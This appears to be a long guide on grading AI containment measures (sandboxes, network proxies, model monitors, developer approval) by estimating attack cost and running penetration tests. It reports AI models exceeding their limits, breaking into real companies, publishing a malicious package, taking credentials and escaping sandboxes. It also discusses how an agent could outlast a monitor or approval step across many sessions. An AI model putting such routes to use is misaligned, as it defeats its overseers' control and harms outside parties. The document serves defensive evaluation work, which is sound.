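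The advice accumulates until nobody can follow it. In the 2016 talk *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Herley calculates that remembering a strong and different password for each of 100 accounts is like memorizing 1,361 digits of pi.

Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 51 Linux kernel defenses and found that three were obsolete. Two had guarded against problems with features that the kernel's developers had since removed, and the third checked for a number that never changed. The project that promotes such defenses still recommended two of the three.

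Herley's argument still leaves a grader two ways to test the claim that a measure is necessary. The first is to add a time limit, since the argument applies to predictions without one. If the prediction is "someone will break in within a month if we drop this measure", a month without a break-in would refute it. The second, more useful way is to state a goal, because Herley accepts that people can check whether a system meets one. If the goal is that no request from the container reaches any site except the package site, and the proxy achieves this alone, then the monitor is not necessary for that goal. The company might still have chosen the wrong goal, as Herley points out, but it can now test whether the monitor is necessary for the goal it chose.

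The grader should ask which attack the measure stops, and disregard claims that a breach would have happened without it. If nobody can name such an attack, the grader should classify the measure as reassurance until someone can.

### A disputed case: hiding the kernel's location

The table leaves the container's category open because it depends on how well the Linux kernel resists attacks from the programs that run on it. One defense, kernel address space layout randomization (KASLR), loads the kernel at a random place in memory each time the machine starts, so an attacker who finds a way to overwrite memory doesn't know what they are overwriting. Carlini and colleagues call this a hard barrier. Their other example is a rule that no part of memory may be both writable and executable.

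The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Self-Protection* calls a defense deterministic if it always holds, such as read-only memory, which nobody can write to. It classes KASLR as a "probabilistic" defense, one that works only until the attacker has learned enough about the running system. The kernel developer Kees Cook says that probabilistic defenses tend to be weaker, since an information leak can defeat them, but that they still have "very practical real-world value" (Cook, *Linux Kernel Self-Protection*, 2017).

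In Anthropic's own results, KASLR looks like friction or a barrier depending on where the attacker starts. It did not stop Mythos Preview's attacks from an ordinary user's account, but the model never turned the flaws it could trigger from another machine into a working attack. An ordinary user's programs run on the kernel and can search it for leaks, while a remote attacker has much less access to it. At least one way past KASLR required no programming error, only the kernel's intended behavior.

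It's hard to say how much of the remote failure was due to KASLR, since Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layers of defense together. FreeBSD, another operating system, gives a rough idea of what happens without KASLR, because it doesn't randomize its kernel's location. In several hours and without human help, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and wrote an attack that gives a remote stranger full control of certain servers. This suggests that KASLR matters against remote attackers, but the comparison is weak because FreeBSD differs from Linux in many ways and another standard protection didn't cover the code with the flaw.

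Hu and colleagues have broader evidence on attackers who start with an ordinary user's access. They collected 121 public attacks on the Linux kernel and checked which of the 51 defenses each attack could get past. Thirty-one of the defenses failed against at least one attack, and no attack got past the other 20. They sort the ways of getting past a defense into three kinds: breaking an assumption it relies on, disabling or corrupting the defense itself, and learning or controlling the information it checks. KASLR is the only defense they list under all three.

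A defense's type does help predict whether it survives here, since the 20 surviving defenses work mainly by isolation and by enforcing permissions. But one of the 20 randomizes the position of the kernel's stack, an area of working memory, so it depends on a secret, as KASLR does. An attack also got past a fixed rule about where the kernel's code may jump, because the rule works only if nobody can change that code. "Effective" means only that no public attack in the collection had succeeded, so the real number of effective defenses may be lower than 20.

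Sorting measures by type therefore helps decide what to test first, but it is a poor way to decide the grade. Knowing where the adversary starts would have settled most of this dispute. The coding agent has a shell in a container that shares the host's kernel, so it starts from the position in which Mythos Preview succeeded. For this agent, KASLR is at best friction that takes a lot of work to overcome, and the grader should not count the container as a barrier without testing it. A virtual machine would be more likely to contain the agent.

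### Whether an imperfect check is worth having

The company's monitor is a model that checks another model's commands, and some engineers think such checks are useless for security. In *LLMs Are Not Security Mitigations*, Kellogg considers an application in which one model writes database commands and another reviews them before they run. An attacker who can influence the first model can influence the reviewer too, and adding more reviewers only repeats the problem. Kellogg concludes that against a competent attacker the review "holds no value". Reviewers also reject good code, and an application that retries after each rejection can overload itself and stop working. Kellogg would rather give the application a read-only database account.

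*AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, from the security firm TrustedSec, is more positive about imperfect defenses. It covers AI-assisted attacks in general rather than model reviewers, but much of it applies to reviewers too. An attack usually has several stages, and each one gives the defender another chance to stop it. Defenses that do not stop an attack outright can still make it less reliable and force the attacker to use more resources.

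TrustedSec also gives reasons to doubt how long the added difficulty will last. Most organizations' defenses have gaps left by exceptions, old systems and half-finished deployments, and AI makes it easy to keep looking for them. A researcher using an AI model recently found a way for a stranger to take over a standard WordPress site. The work took about a weekend, even though WordPress has half a billion installations and people had studied its code for more than twenty years. TrustedSec advises spending money on the stages that don't depend on human judgment.

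Kellogg is right that the monitor can't be a barrier, but a monitor that an attacker can always get past may still have value if getting past it takes effort or leaves a trace. Whether it does depends on where the attacker practices. An attacker with a copy of the monitor can try a thousand versions of an attack in private and send only one that passes. The company then sees no failed attempts, and the monitor has added little but delay. An attacker that must practice on the live monitor leaves a record of its failures, which a person can read. The coding agent must practice this way as long as it can't get a copy of the monitor into its container. The outsider who plants instructions may well have a copy to practice on.

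Some harmful actions also look normal to a monitor. Anthropic says that a classifier had nothing anomalous to detect in the exercise with the deceived employee. A monitor may therefore stop most harmful actions of one kind but almost none of another.

Kellogg thinks a model reviewer is useful if it only watches and raises concerns, because then it can't bring down the service. Anthropic prefers to inspect tool output before the agent reads it, even though this slows the agent down, because once hidden instructions have misled the agent, the log may show only an ordinary authorized request. For the source code claim, Anthropic's approach seems better. Nobody can recall the code once it has left, so an alarm afterwards would come too late. Occasionally blocking a command by mistake does the company much less harm.

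### What friction is good for

Friction works best against accidents. An agent about to delete the wrong directory by mistake won't study the approval rules or reword its request to get past them, so a pause and a second look may be enough. Kellogg similarly says that content filters guard against accidental bad output but not against a deliberate attack. When Claude Code's auto mode catches overeager actions, the benefit is mostly of this kind. Anthropic describes auto mode as a layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

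The person who reviews an agent's action has to understand it. Anthropic relies on approval in Claude Code partly because most of its users are developers who can read commands. It does not expect office workers using Cowork to judge shell code, so it relies on fixed boundaries there. For example, Cowork can let the agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them. A small barrier like this is better than a warning when a particular accident would be very damaging.

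Friction also uses up developers' attention, so the software company could require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a directory or changing the project's release settings, and let the agent do everything else inside the container. Developers would get fewer requests and so have more reason to read each one. The change would weaken the database claim very little, because that claim depends mainly on the missing credentials and the proxy.

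## Estimating what it would cost to get past a measure

To check whether developer approval is only friction and the proxy is a real barrier, a grader has to estimate the attack cost of each: the time, skill, information, equipment and money that someone would need to defeat it. The label "friction" leaves open whether an adversary would need an afternoon or a year to get past developer approval, and the label "barrier" assumes that the adversary lacks the resources to find a flaw in the proxy.

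### The work factor

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, took the basic method from physical security analysis. It compares the work needed to get around a mechanism, known as the work factor, with the resources of a potential attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing one guess every ten seconds would need about 53 days nonstop to try them all, so the password might be good enough. A computer trying a million guesses a second would finish in less than half a second.

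Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the principle applies only imperfectly to computers. An attacker can defeat a password by trying every possibility, and the number of possibilities determines how much work this takes. Many other mechanisms, including the proxy, can't be defeated this way. An attacker can get past them only indirectly, such as by waiting for the hardware to fail or searching for a mistake in the implementation. Saltzer and Schroeder thought reliable estimates of how long this would take were "very difficult to make". They also warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can lead to false confidence in the system as a whole.

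The effort needed to get past a measure is therefore easiest to calculate for friction and hardest for barriers, though a grader would prefer the opposite. A limit on password guesses needs one line of arithmetic, but the proxy needs an estimate of how long a skilled searcher would take to find a mistake that may not exist. Evaluators of computer products and testers of safes have had to produce such numbers anyway. The evaluators rely heavily on judgment, while the safe testers time how long it takes to break in with drills.

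### Scoring an attack on a computer product

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products such as smart cards and firewalls. Its evaluators call the effort an attack requires "attack potential". They estimate it by scoring the attack on five factors and adding up the points, as described in their manual, *CEM:2022* (2022).

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
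| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six, 19 for longer |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical |
| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
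| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialized, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several kinds of bespoke |

Elapsed time includes finding the flaw, working out the attack and carrying it out. A total of 0 to 9 points makes the attack Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. *Risk management-based security evaluation model for telemedicine systems* uses the same bands.

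Suppose an expert (6 points) could defeat a firewall in three weeks (4), using design documents that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3). The expert needs easy access to the device (1) and an ordinary laptop (0). The total is 14, so the attack is Moderate. The firewall would fail an evaluation that required it to resist Moderate attackers, because passing requires every workable attack to score at least 20 points, the threshold for High. It could still pass at the level below.

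Under Common Criteria, evaluators need to score an attack only when they doubt whether the stated attacker could carry it out. If they find a workable attack that is beyond that attacker's means, they still report it as a "residual vulnerability". Both practices would suit a grader of AI containment. Reporting residual vulnerabilities is especially useful because an attack that is beyond an attacker's means this year may be feasible next year.

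Two attacks with the same point total can make very different demands on an attacker. *Cost of Attack*, a talk published by the computing association USENIX, observes that an attacker with plenty of one resource needs less of the others. But in one of its examples, an outside auditor's attack on a client produced enough special knowledge to get into the client's network, then set off alarms, and the attackers ran out of time. More knowledge would not necessarily have made up for the lack of time. A grader should therefore compare the adversary with the attack row by row and use the total only as a summary.

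Evaluators also have to interpret the points for each kind of product. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, does this for one family of hardware, drawing on evaluators' experience with it. Anyone scoring a sandbox has to make similar decisions, such as whether ten agents working for a day count as one day or ten.

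### Scoring a safe

Safe testers need less judgment because they break into the safe. Under the European standard, *EN 1143-1:2019* (2019), a team attacks a specimen with tools and times the work. The result, in resistance units, is

R = Σ(t × c) + ΣB

where t is the number of minutes the team works with a tool, c is that tool's coefficient, and B is a fixed value for each tool used. A more powerful tool has a higher coefficient, so a safe earns more credit for surviving five minutes of a heavy cutter than five minutes of a crowbar. The fixed value gives credit for the attacker's having to bring the tool at all.

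BSI's *BS EN 1143-1*, a guide from the British standards body, explains that the tests establish one minimum value for complete access and, for safes, another for partial access. Partial access means roughly a hole big enough for a hand. The requirements for the first five numbered grades are:

| Grade | Partial access | Complete access |
|---|---|---|
| I | 30 | 50 |
| II | 50 | 80 |
| III | 80 | 120 |
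| IV | 120 | 180 |
| V | 180 | 270 |

Suppose, using invented values, that the team drills for six minutes with a tool whose coefficient is 10 and fixed value is 15, then pries for four minutes with a bar whose coefficient is 5 and fixed value is 0. If the safe is then fully open, its resistance value is (6 × 10) + (4 × 5) + 15 = 95 units. That is too low for Grade III but enough for Grade II, provided that partial access took at least 50 units and the team found no attack with a lower value.

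Resistance units are only a rough measure of how long it takes to force a safe open, although the safe maker Rottner Tresor tells customers that they express this time. The ten minutes in this example came to 95 units, but ten minutes with the bar alone would have come to 50.

Graders of AI containment have no table of coefficients, but they can use the same reasoning. A sandbox deserves more credit for holding ten hours against a strong agent than against a weak one. The number of hours an attack took means little unless the grader also records which model carried it out and with what tools.

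### What bounties and exploit prices reveal

Market prices may have an advantage over points, since the buyers are spending their own money. Many software companies pay bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws so that the company can fix them. Brokers also buy exploits, or working attacks, and usually sell them to governments that want the flaws left unfixed. In 2024 Google began offering $250,000 for a full escape from a virtual machine running on KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. In 2025 Apple raised its top reward to $2 million, for attacks comparable to commercial spyware.

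If somebody claims a bounty, the grader learns that at least one person could do the work and was willing to hand it over for that sum. An attack could still cost more than the bounty, because the winner may have been lucky or may have found the flaw while working on something else, and the bounty doesn't cover the time of everyone who looked and found nothing.

An unclaimed bounty is harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody can get past the measure for that amount of money, or perhaps the people who can have a better offer, would rather use the attack themselves, or have never heard of the program. A large, well-known bounty that stays unclaimed for years is some evidence that the measure is strong, but only against people who would have claimed the bounty.

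The price of an exploit depends on its value to the buyer as well as what it cost the seller to develop. An exploit for a popular phone can sell for millions because it works on so many phones. An equally difficult exploit for the software company's own proxy might have no buyers, so the lack of a market price isn't evidence that the proxy is strong.

These differences make it misleading to compare the cost of finding a flaw with the price of a finished exploit. Live in the Future, a blog, compares what Anthropic spent on finding flaws with AI to the price of a $5 million exploit. The best-known flaw from that spending lets an attacker crash a computer, but a buyer who pays $5 million presumably wants an attack that takes control of a valuable target and works every time. Much of the price is for turning a flaw into such an attack, so the comparison greatly exaggerates how much cheaper AI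 has made it to produce one.

Exploit prices are also irrelevant to some adversaries. An outsider who plants instructions for the coding agent could buy an exploit, but the agent itself has no money and no way to reach a broker.

### The $50 run and the $20,000 search

Anthropic's spending figures are more useful than most market prices because they include the cost of failed attempts. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview search OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and gave each copy of the model a different file to focus on. The most serious flaw found in about a thousand runs was 27 years old and lets a stranger crash machines over the network. The whole search also produced several dozen other findings and cost under $20,000.

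The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues say that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody can know in advance which run will succeed. An estimate of what it costs to find such a flaw should therefore include the runs that fail.

The $20,000 therefore belongs in the grade, with a note on what it bought. If any of the findings would satisfy an attacker, and there were forty of them, each cost at most $500 on average. If only the most serious one would do, it cost the whole $20,000. For the coding agent, a finding counts only if it leads to the database or gets the source code out, and a way of crashing a machine probably does neither.

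Finding a flaw is also only the first step in an attack. Carlini and colleagues spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs against FFmpeg, a program that many services use to handle video. The model found several important flaws, including one that people and automated tests had missed for 16 years. The researchers thought it would be hard to turn that one into a working attack. A grader who took $10,000 as the cost of breaking into a video service would leave out the cost of developing the attack.

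The $20,000 estimate could be too high or too low. It is based on one success in a thousand runs, and an attacker might succeed on the tenth run or the five-thousandth. It also covers only the running of the model, not the labor of setting up the search and checking the results.

A failed search gives a lower bound on the cost of success. Several thousand scans of Linux produced no working remote attack, so finding one this way would have cost more than Anthropic spent. At the OpenBSD rate of up to $20 a run, three thousand scans would have cost up to $60,000. A grader could record "more than about $60,000, for this model searching in this way", but could not claim that an attacker with a better method would have to spend as much.

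### Paying once and reusing the result

Once someone has found a way through a software barrier, repeating it may cost almost nothing. An attacker who has spent $20,000 finding a flaw in a program can often use it against every copy of that program, and so can anyone the attacker tells. This is very different from breaking into safes, where a burglar who has spent ten minutes drilling through one must spend about ten minutes on the next.

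For this reason, people who evaluate smart cards under Common Criteria give separate scores for working out an attack and for carrying it out again. A grader can likewise record the effort needed for the first success separately from the effort needed for each later one. The coding agent's sessions can leave notes for one another, so in a month of 2,000 sessions, only the first success requires searching for a way past the measure.

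Fixing the flaw removes the easy route, but only on machines that have the fix. It can make the others easier to attack, because attackers can learn from the published patch where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025, all already patched. The model picked 40 that looked usable and tried to write an attack with each, and more than half succeeded. If the company is slow to update the kernel under its containers, the agent can start from a published flaw instead of searching for a new one.

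The company can also make an attacker repeat work by changing the secrets the attacker has learned. For example, somebody who steals a Cowork session token has to steal another when the session ends, whereas a flaw in the proxy remains useful until someone fixes it. Using a different password on each machine also forces the attacker to steal more than one. When scoring a secret, the grader should therefore ask how many places use it and how soon it changes.

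### How AI changes the inputs

Anthropic says the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit software flaws "have all dropped dramatically". Scoring each Common Criteria factor separately shows the change more exactly. The expert's attack on the firewall scored 14 points. If a proficient person with a model like Mythos Preview can do the same work in a day, the time score falls from 4 to 0 and the expertise score from 6 to 3.

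The equipment score may rise, however. When only selected partners could use Mythos Preview, an evaluator could have classed it as bespoke equipment, a category that includes tools with restricted distribution. That adds 7 points and brings the total back to 14. Once anybody can buy an equally capable model, the equipment score drops to 0 and the total to 7, so the attack's rating falls from Moderate to Basic even though the firewall hasn't changed.

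Keeping the design private also gives less protection than it used to. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could reconstruct plausible source code from a program distributed without it, and they used this to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. If the model could do the same with the firewall, the attacker would no longer need the confidential documents, and the total would fall to 4.

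The window of opportunity changes much less as models improve, because a better model doesn't get longer access than the system's owner allows. The software company therefore has more control over this factor than over any other. It could shorten sessions, run fewer at once or stop the agent from leaving notes. But a contained agent starts with generous access because the company wants it working all day.

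A stronger AI model can also reduce the number of attempts an attacker has to pay for. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' JavaScript code, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. If each attempt had cost the same, each success would have been about ninety times cheaper. Stronger models usually cost more to run, but even if each attempt had cost ten times as much, a success would have been about nine times cheaper. This was one model generation and one program, so the exact factor won't carry over to a proxy, but it shows that an estimate based on an older model's success rate can be badly wrong.

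### Whether anyone can measure security

Some security researchers doubt that numbers like these mean much. The computer scientist Steve Bellovin debated Andrew Jaquith on the question at MetriCon 1.0, a 2006 workshop on security metrics. According to the summary USENIX published, Bellovin argued that software is too brittle for security metrics to be feasible. A thicker steel door takes longer to cut, and a tester can time it, but a program can resist every attack for years and then fail completely when somebody finds one mistake. Programs that defend other programs can contain such mistakes too.

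The OpenBSD flaw is a good example of what worried Bellovin. Just before Mythos Preview found it, anyone estimating the cost of crashing an OpenBSD machine could have given a high figure and supported it by pointing to 27 years in which nobody had reported that flaw. The estimate would have been wrong, because the search that found the flaw cost less than a car.

Jaquith agreed that measurement without a model of how attacks work would not be enough in the end, but wanted people to start measuring something. He said a good metric is consistent, cheap to gather, expressed as a number, given in units and specific to its context. Attack cost does fairly well on the last three if the grader names the adversary and the asset. It does worse on consistency, because two graders may well disagree about whether an attack needs an expert, and on cheapness, because the best way to find out is an expensive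 search.

In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Vilhelm Verendel surveyed research from 1981 to 2008 that tried to express security in numbers. He found that most of the methods had not been validated against real data, and that many relied on assumptions from other fields that had little support in security. NIST, the US standards agency, has similarly complained that researchers had reported relatively little about metrics "proven useful in practice". A grader could ask for the same kind of evidence about the Common Criteria points, such as data on whether attacks that score 20 are rarer in practice than attacks that score 14.

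Shostack, in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, replied that "security" is too broad to test. Nobody can give a person's health as one correct number either, but doctors measure many useful parts of it. He would rather test narrower claims, and he thinks a measurement can improve decisions without being exactly correct. A reader's comment on his post points out that Verendel's survey found only that nobody had yet shown quantification to work, and did not reject the idea itself.

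Shostack's reply justifies estimating the cost of one attack on one measure, but it doesn't answer Bellovin, because a cheaper attack that nobody has thought of may always exist. The estimate can therefore show that a measure fails much more reliably than it can show that one holds. If a known attack costs $500 and the adversary has $1,000, the measure is not a barrier. If the cheapest known attack costs $1 million, the true cost is at most $1 million, and a grader who writes "at least" makes the mistake Bellovin warned about.

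### Scoring the proxy and the approval step

For the coding agent, a grader can use the Common Criteria factors and give a range where the evidence doesn't support a single value. The source code claim is the better one to use because the agent already has the code and only needs to get it out. The claim assumes the agent knows how the measures work, so knowledge of the target scores 0 throughout. The other scores are judgments, and another grader might reasonably change several of them.

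| Measure | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, if the package site accepts uploads | 0 | 0–3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–3 |
| Proxy that the company wrote itself | 0–7 | 3–6 | 0 | 0–1 | 0 | 3–14 |
| Proxy that is a well-tested product | 4–19 | 6–8 | 0 | 0–4 | 0–4 | 10–35 |
| Developer approval | 0–1 | 0–3 | 0 | 0–1 | 0 | 0–5 |

The last two proxy rows assume that the package site accepts downloads only. If it also accepts uploads, the agent doesn't need to defeat the proxy, however good it is. Somebody at the company can probably check this in an hour, and doing so would improve the estimate more than further thought about the other scores.

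The low end for a well-tested proxy assumes an expert who finds a new flaw within a month and can practice freely on the live proxy. The high end assumes a flaw that takes more than six months to find and requires several kinds of expert, some special equipment and access that the company can restrict. In one real case, OpenAI's agents took from around April until late May to find their way out. That scores 7 for taking up to two months and 6 for expert skill, for a total of 13. This was a single incident involving many agents, so it can't settle the score for a different proxy, but it is a reason to take the low end seriously.

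The claim gives the adversary one month, but if each of the 2,000 sessions lasts an hour, the agent can do 2,000 hours of work in that time, about as much as one person does in a year. Work of this kind can often be split between sessions, as Anthropic showed by giving each run its own file. The grader should not assume that the one-month limit protects the proxy unless the work has steps that must be done in order.

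The price of a search won't protect the proxy either, because the company pays for the agent's sessions. At 100 sessions a day, a search of a thousand runs, the size of the OpenBSD one, would take ten working days. This comparison overstates the agent's chances in some ways. The model in Anthropic's runs had the target's source code and no other task, whereas an agent that spends a session probing the proxy isn't fixing bugs, and a developer may notice. Limiting the length of each session would still restrict the agent more than the price of the search would.

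Developer approval is easier to estimate because the agent can ask again after a refusal. Nobody has measured how often the company's developers would approve a harmful command that looked like routine work. Suppose they catch 99 in 100, which would be very good for tired people, and the agent makes one such request per session. It would need 100 attempts on average, or one day of sessions. If developers caught 999 in 1,000, it would need about ten working days. In either case, the agent would probably succeed within a month unless a refusal led someone to stop it. The agent doesn't need approval for commands the company hasn't classed as risky.

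The whole range for approval lies in the Basic band, so the grader can classify approval as friction with some confidence, even though every number in the row is a guess. The range for a well-tested proxy runs from Enhanced-Basic to Beyond High. Recording its midpoint, about 22, would mean rating the proxy's resistance High with almost no evidence. Since the claim is that the agent will not get the code out, the grader should use the low end, which is 10 for a well-tested product and 3 for a proxy the company wrote. Until someone has checked whether the package site accepts uploads, the low end is 0.

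## Testing the measure by trying to break it

The scores for the coding agent's proxy run from 0 to 35 points, and a grader can't narrow that range much unless somebody attacks the proxy. A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break through a defense, within agreed limits, to learn how strong it is. Companies have paid for these tests for decades, so a grader of AI containment can borrow most of the procedure.

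*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, written for NIST by Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers gather information and look for possible weaknesses during discovery, then try to exploit those weaknesses during the attack. They alternate between these two phases because a partial success usually shows them more of the system.

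Europe has stricter rules for finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to undergo an advanced penetration test at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal news site. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the criteria for which firms must be tested and the requirements for each phase of the test. The European Central Bank (ECB) is responsible for the tests at the largest banks and may change how often they take place (ECB, 2025). The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is the handbook for these tests, in which testers imitate real attackers on a bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks.

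For a containment measure, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Confirm that the measure is in place.
2. Agree on the scope and on when to stop.
3. Decide how much the testers know.
4. Set a budget of time, attempts and money.
5. Attack, and adapt to the defense.
6. Record the routes that failed as well as those that worked.
7. Fix the weaknesses and test again.

### Confirming that the measure is in place

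A grader who attacks a proxy that isn't switched on learns nothing about the proxy. The attack can also do damage, as the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 show.

Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. By the next day, its search through 141,006 runs had found the three incidents, which involved six runs and three models. All three incidents involved test environments from Irregular, a company that provides hacking exercises for Anthropic. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, machines that both believed were sealed had internet access.

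In four runs of one exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. Claude broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude published a malicious software package that stayed on the public internet for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude took and used. In the third, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Claude used basic methods in every case, but the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. The earliest incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months.

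Anthropic concluded that checking every path to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped expose the problem sooner. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it conceded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", namely the configuration of the environment. By then, Anthropic had also searched transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking through its own sandbox software, but it did find several misconfigurations that models had used. None of them led to a compromise of outside systems.

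A grader should look for wrong settings before looking for clever attacks. Scarfone and colleagues say that misconfigurations are usually easy to exploit, and that reading a system's documents and settings is more likely to reveal them than attacking it.

For the coding agent, confirmation might take an afternoon. The grader opens an ordinary session, set up exactly as the developers' sessions are, and does the following from inside the container:

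- request a public web page, which the proxy should block
- download a package, which should work (if nothing works, the network may simply be down, and the blocked web page proves nothing)
- send a harmless file to the package site, with its operator's permission, to see whether it accepts uploads
- search for anything that looks like a production credential
- run one command that should need approval and another that should set off the monitor.

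Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It makes sense to check again at the end, in case somebody changed a setting during the test.

Confirming that the containment measure worked as intended would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. Finding such a flaw requires attacking the measure.

### Agreeing on the scope and when to stop

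The testers and the system's owner start with a written plan. According to Scarfone and colleagues, it should specify which systems the testers may attack and which are off limits, what activities are allowed, whom to call if something goes wrong, and what would halt the test. If part of the network belongs to someone else, that owner must usually consent in writing too.

The proxy lets the container reach the package site, which belongs to somebody else, so testers who tried to smuggle source code out through the site could end up attacking it. The company could put a copy of the site on its own machine and let the testers attack that. The test would then miss any weakness that only the real site has, and the report should include that limitation.

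The testers also need a specific target. Under the ECB's framework, the bank sets at least one "flag" for each system in scope, such as reading or altering particular data. The framework also requires at least one scenario each for breaching confidentiality, corrupting data and interrupting a service. For the source code claim, the flag could be an invented source file containing a unique string. The testers succeed if the string reaches a machine the company has set aside to stand in for the internet. For the database claim, the flag could be an invented customer record. Flags make it clear whether an attack worked, and the testers can stop as soon as they have the flag.

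When outside organizations test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking, Anthropic wants them to have the model probe its own sandbox before the evaluation starts. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A model needs closer supervision than a hired professional, so people watch it closely, it has no internet access, and ideally the sandbox sits inside a second one. Such a probe is almost exactly the attack needed to test the coding agent's claims.

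Anthropic also asks testers to state the scope as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a description ("You do not have internet access"), which can be false. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package, reasoned early on that publishing it would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope.

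Testers should also confirm that the exercise is solvable, because a model that can't reach its target often looks for another way to finish the task. In two of the three incidents, Claude turned to real systems after it had trouble reaching the fictional one. A monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise should watch the run live and end it if the model acts outside that scope. The second sandbox is still necessary in case the instructions and the monitor both fail.

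### What the testers know and how long they have

Testers who know nothing about a system spend much of their time learning things that a patient attacker would already know. Scarfone and colleagues describe outsider tests, in which the testers get little more than a list of network addresses, and insider tests, in which they get the access and information of an ordinary employee. The coding agent is an insider, and the claims made about it are based on the assumption that it knows how every measure works. Its testers should therefore get the container's settings, the proxy's rules and the workings of the monitor, but not the production credentials or the developers' logins. If the company also wants an outsider test, it should run that one first, because testers can't forget what they learn in the insider test.

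Many AI developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real adversaries to have, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This makes the resulting risk estimate cautious. The ECB gives a similar reason for sharing inside information with testers. Real attackers may have months to prepare and can ignore the law, while testers have limited time and must obey it, so the information makes up for some of the difference.

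The company must also decide which employees to tell about the test. Scarfone and colleagues warn that administrators who expect a test sometimes tighten their settings for it and loosen them afterward. Under the ECB's framework, only a small control team at the bank knows about the test, and the defenders find out when it is over. Secrecy matters less for the proxy because it filters requests the same way whether or not anyone expects a test, provided nobody changes its rules for the occasion. But developers would read commands more carefully if they knew some were fake, so the company should test the approval step by mixing in, without warning them, requests that look harmful but do nothing. Management has to agree first, and the test report shouldn't name the developers who approved the fake requests.

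The scope of the claim should determine the budget for testing it. The claim for the coding agent covers 2,000 sessions over one month, so running only 20 sessions would be a weak test. Anthropic's OpenBSD search cost up to $20 a run, and at that rate a test of 2,000 sessions would cost up to $40,000. A company might well pay that to protect its source code, but not to protect a minor internal tool.

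If the testers get stuck, the company can give them what the ECB calls a "leg-up", meaning access or information they couldn't get themselves. For example, if the testers fail to get past the proxy after two weeks, the company could open one blocked destination and see whether the monitor detects the code leaving. The ECB requires a record of every leg-up. Without that record, a grader might conclude that the testers had got past the proxy on their own when the company had let them through.

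The Frontier Model Forum describes testing containment measures both individually and in combination. The grader should first test the proxy alone, with the approval step and the monitor switched off. Otherwise a developer could refuse to approve an attempt that would have got past the proxy, and the grader would wrongly credit the proxy with stopping it. A combined test better shows how the whole system behaves in use, but makes it harder to tell which part stopped the attack.

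### Attacking and adapting

Testing a defense against a fixed list of known attacks shows only whether it stops those attacks, and its builders may well have worked from the same list. A real adversary can study the defense and change approach after each failure, so testers must do the same. The ECB tells its testers to find another way to their target when something blocks them, rather than follow their scenarios like a script.

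Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that later tests found some published AI defenses to be weaker than their original evaluations had indicated. They argue that the situation is getting worse. For years, the field's standard problem was a narrow one in which an attacker could change each pixel of an image by a tiny amount, and won if the software then mislabeled the image. Researchers agreed on what the attacker could do and what counted as a win, and automated searches reliably found the worst cases, but the problem is still unsolved.

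Language models are much harder to evaluate. There is no formal definition of a harmful answer, and an attacker can type anything. Automated searches do badly on text, and when Rando and colleagues wrote in February 2025, skilled people still found better attacks than software did. Researchers often use another model to judge whether an attack worked, but attackers can fool the judge too. If the defense relies on a filter similar to the judge, both will miss the same attacks, and the defense may get an undeserved, nearly perfect score. Companies also update their models without saying so, which makes tests hard to repeat.

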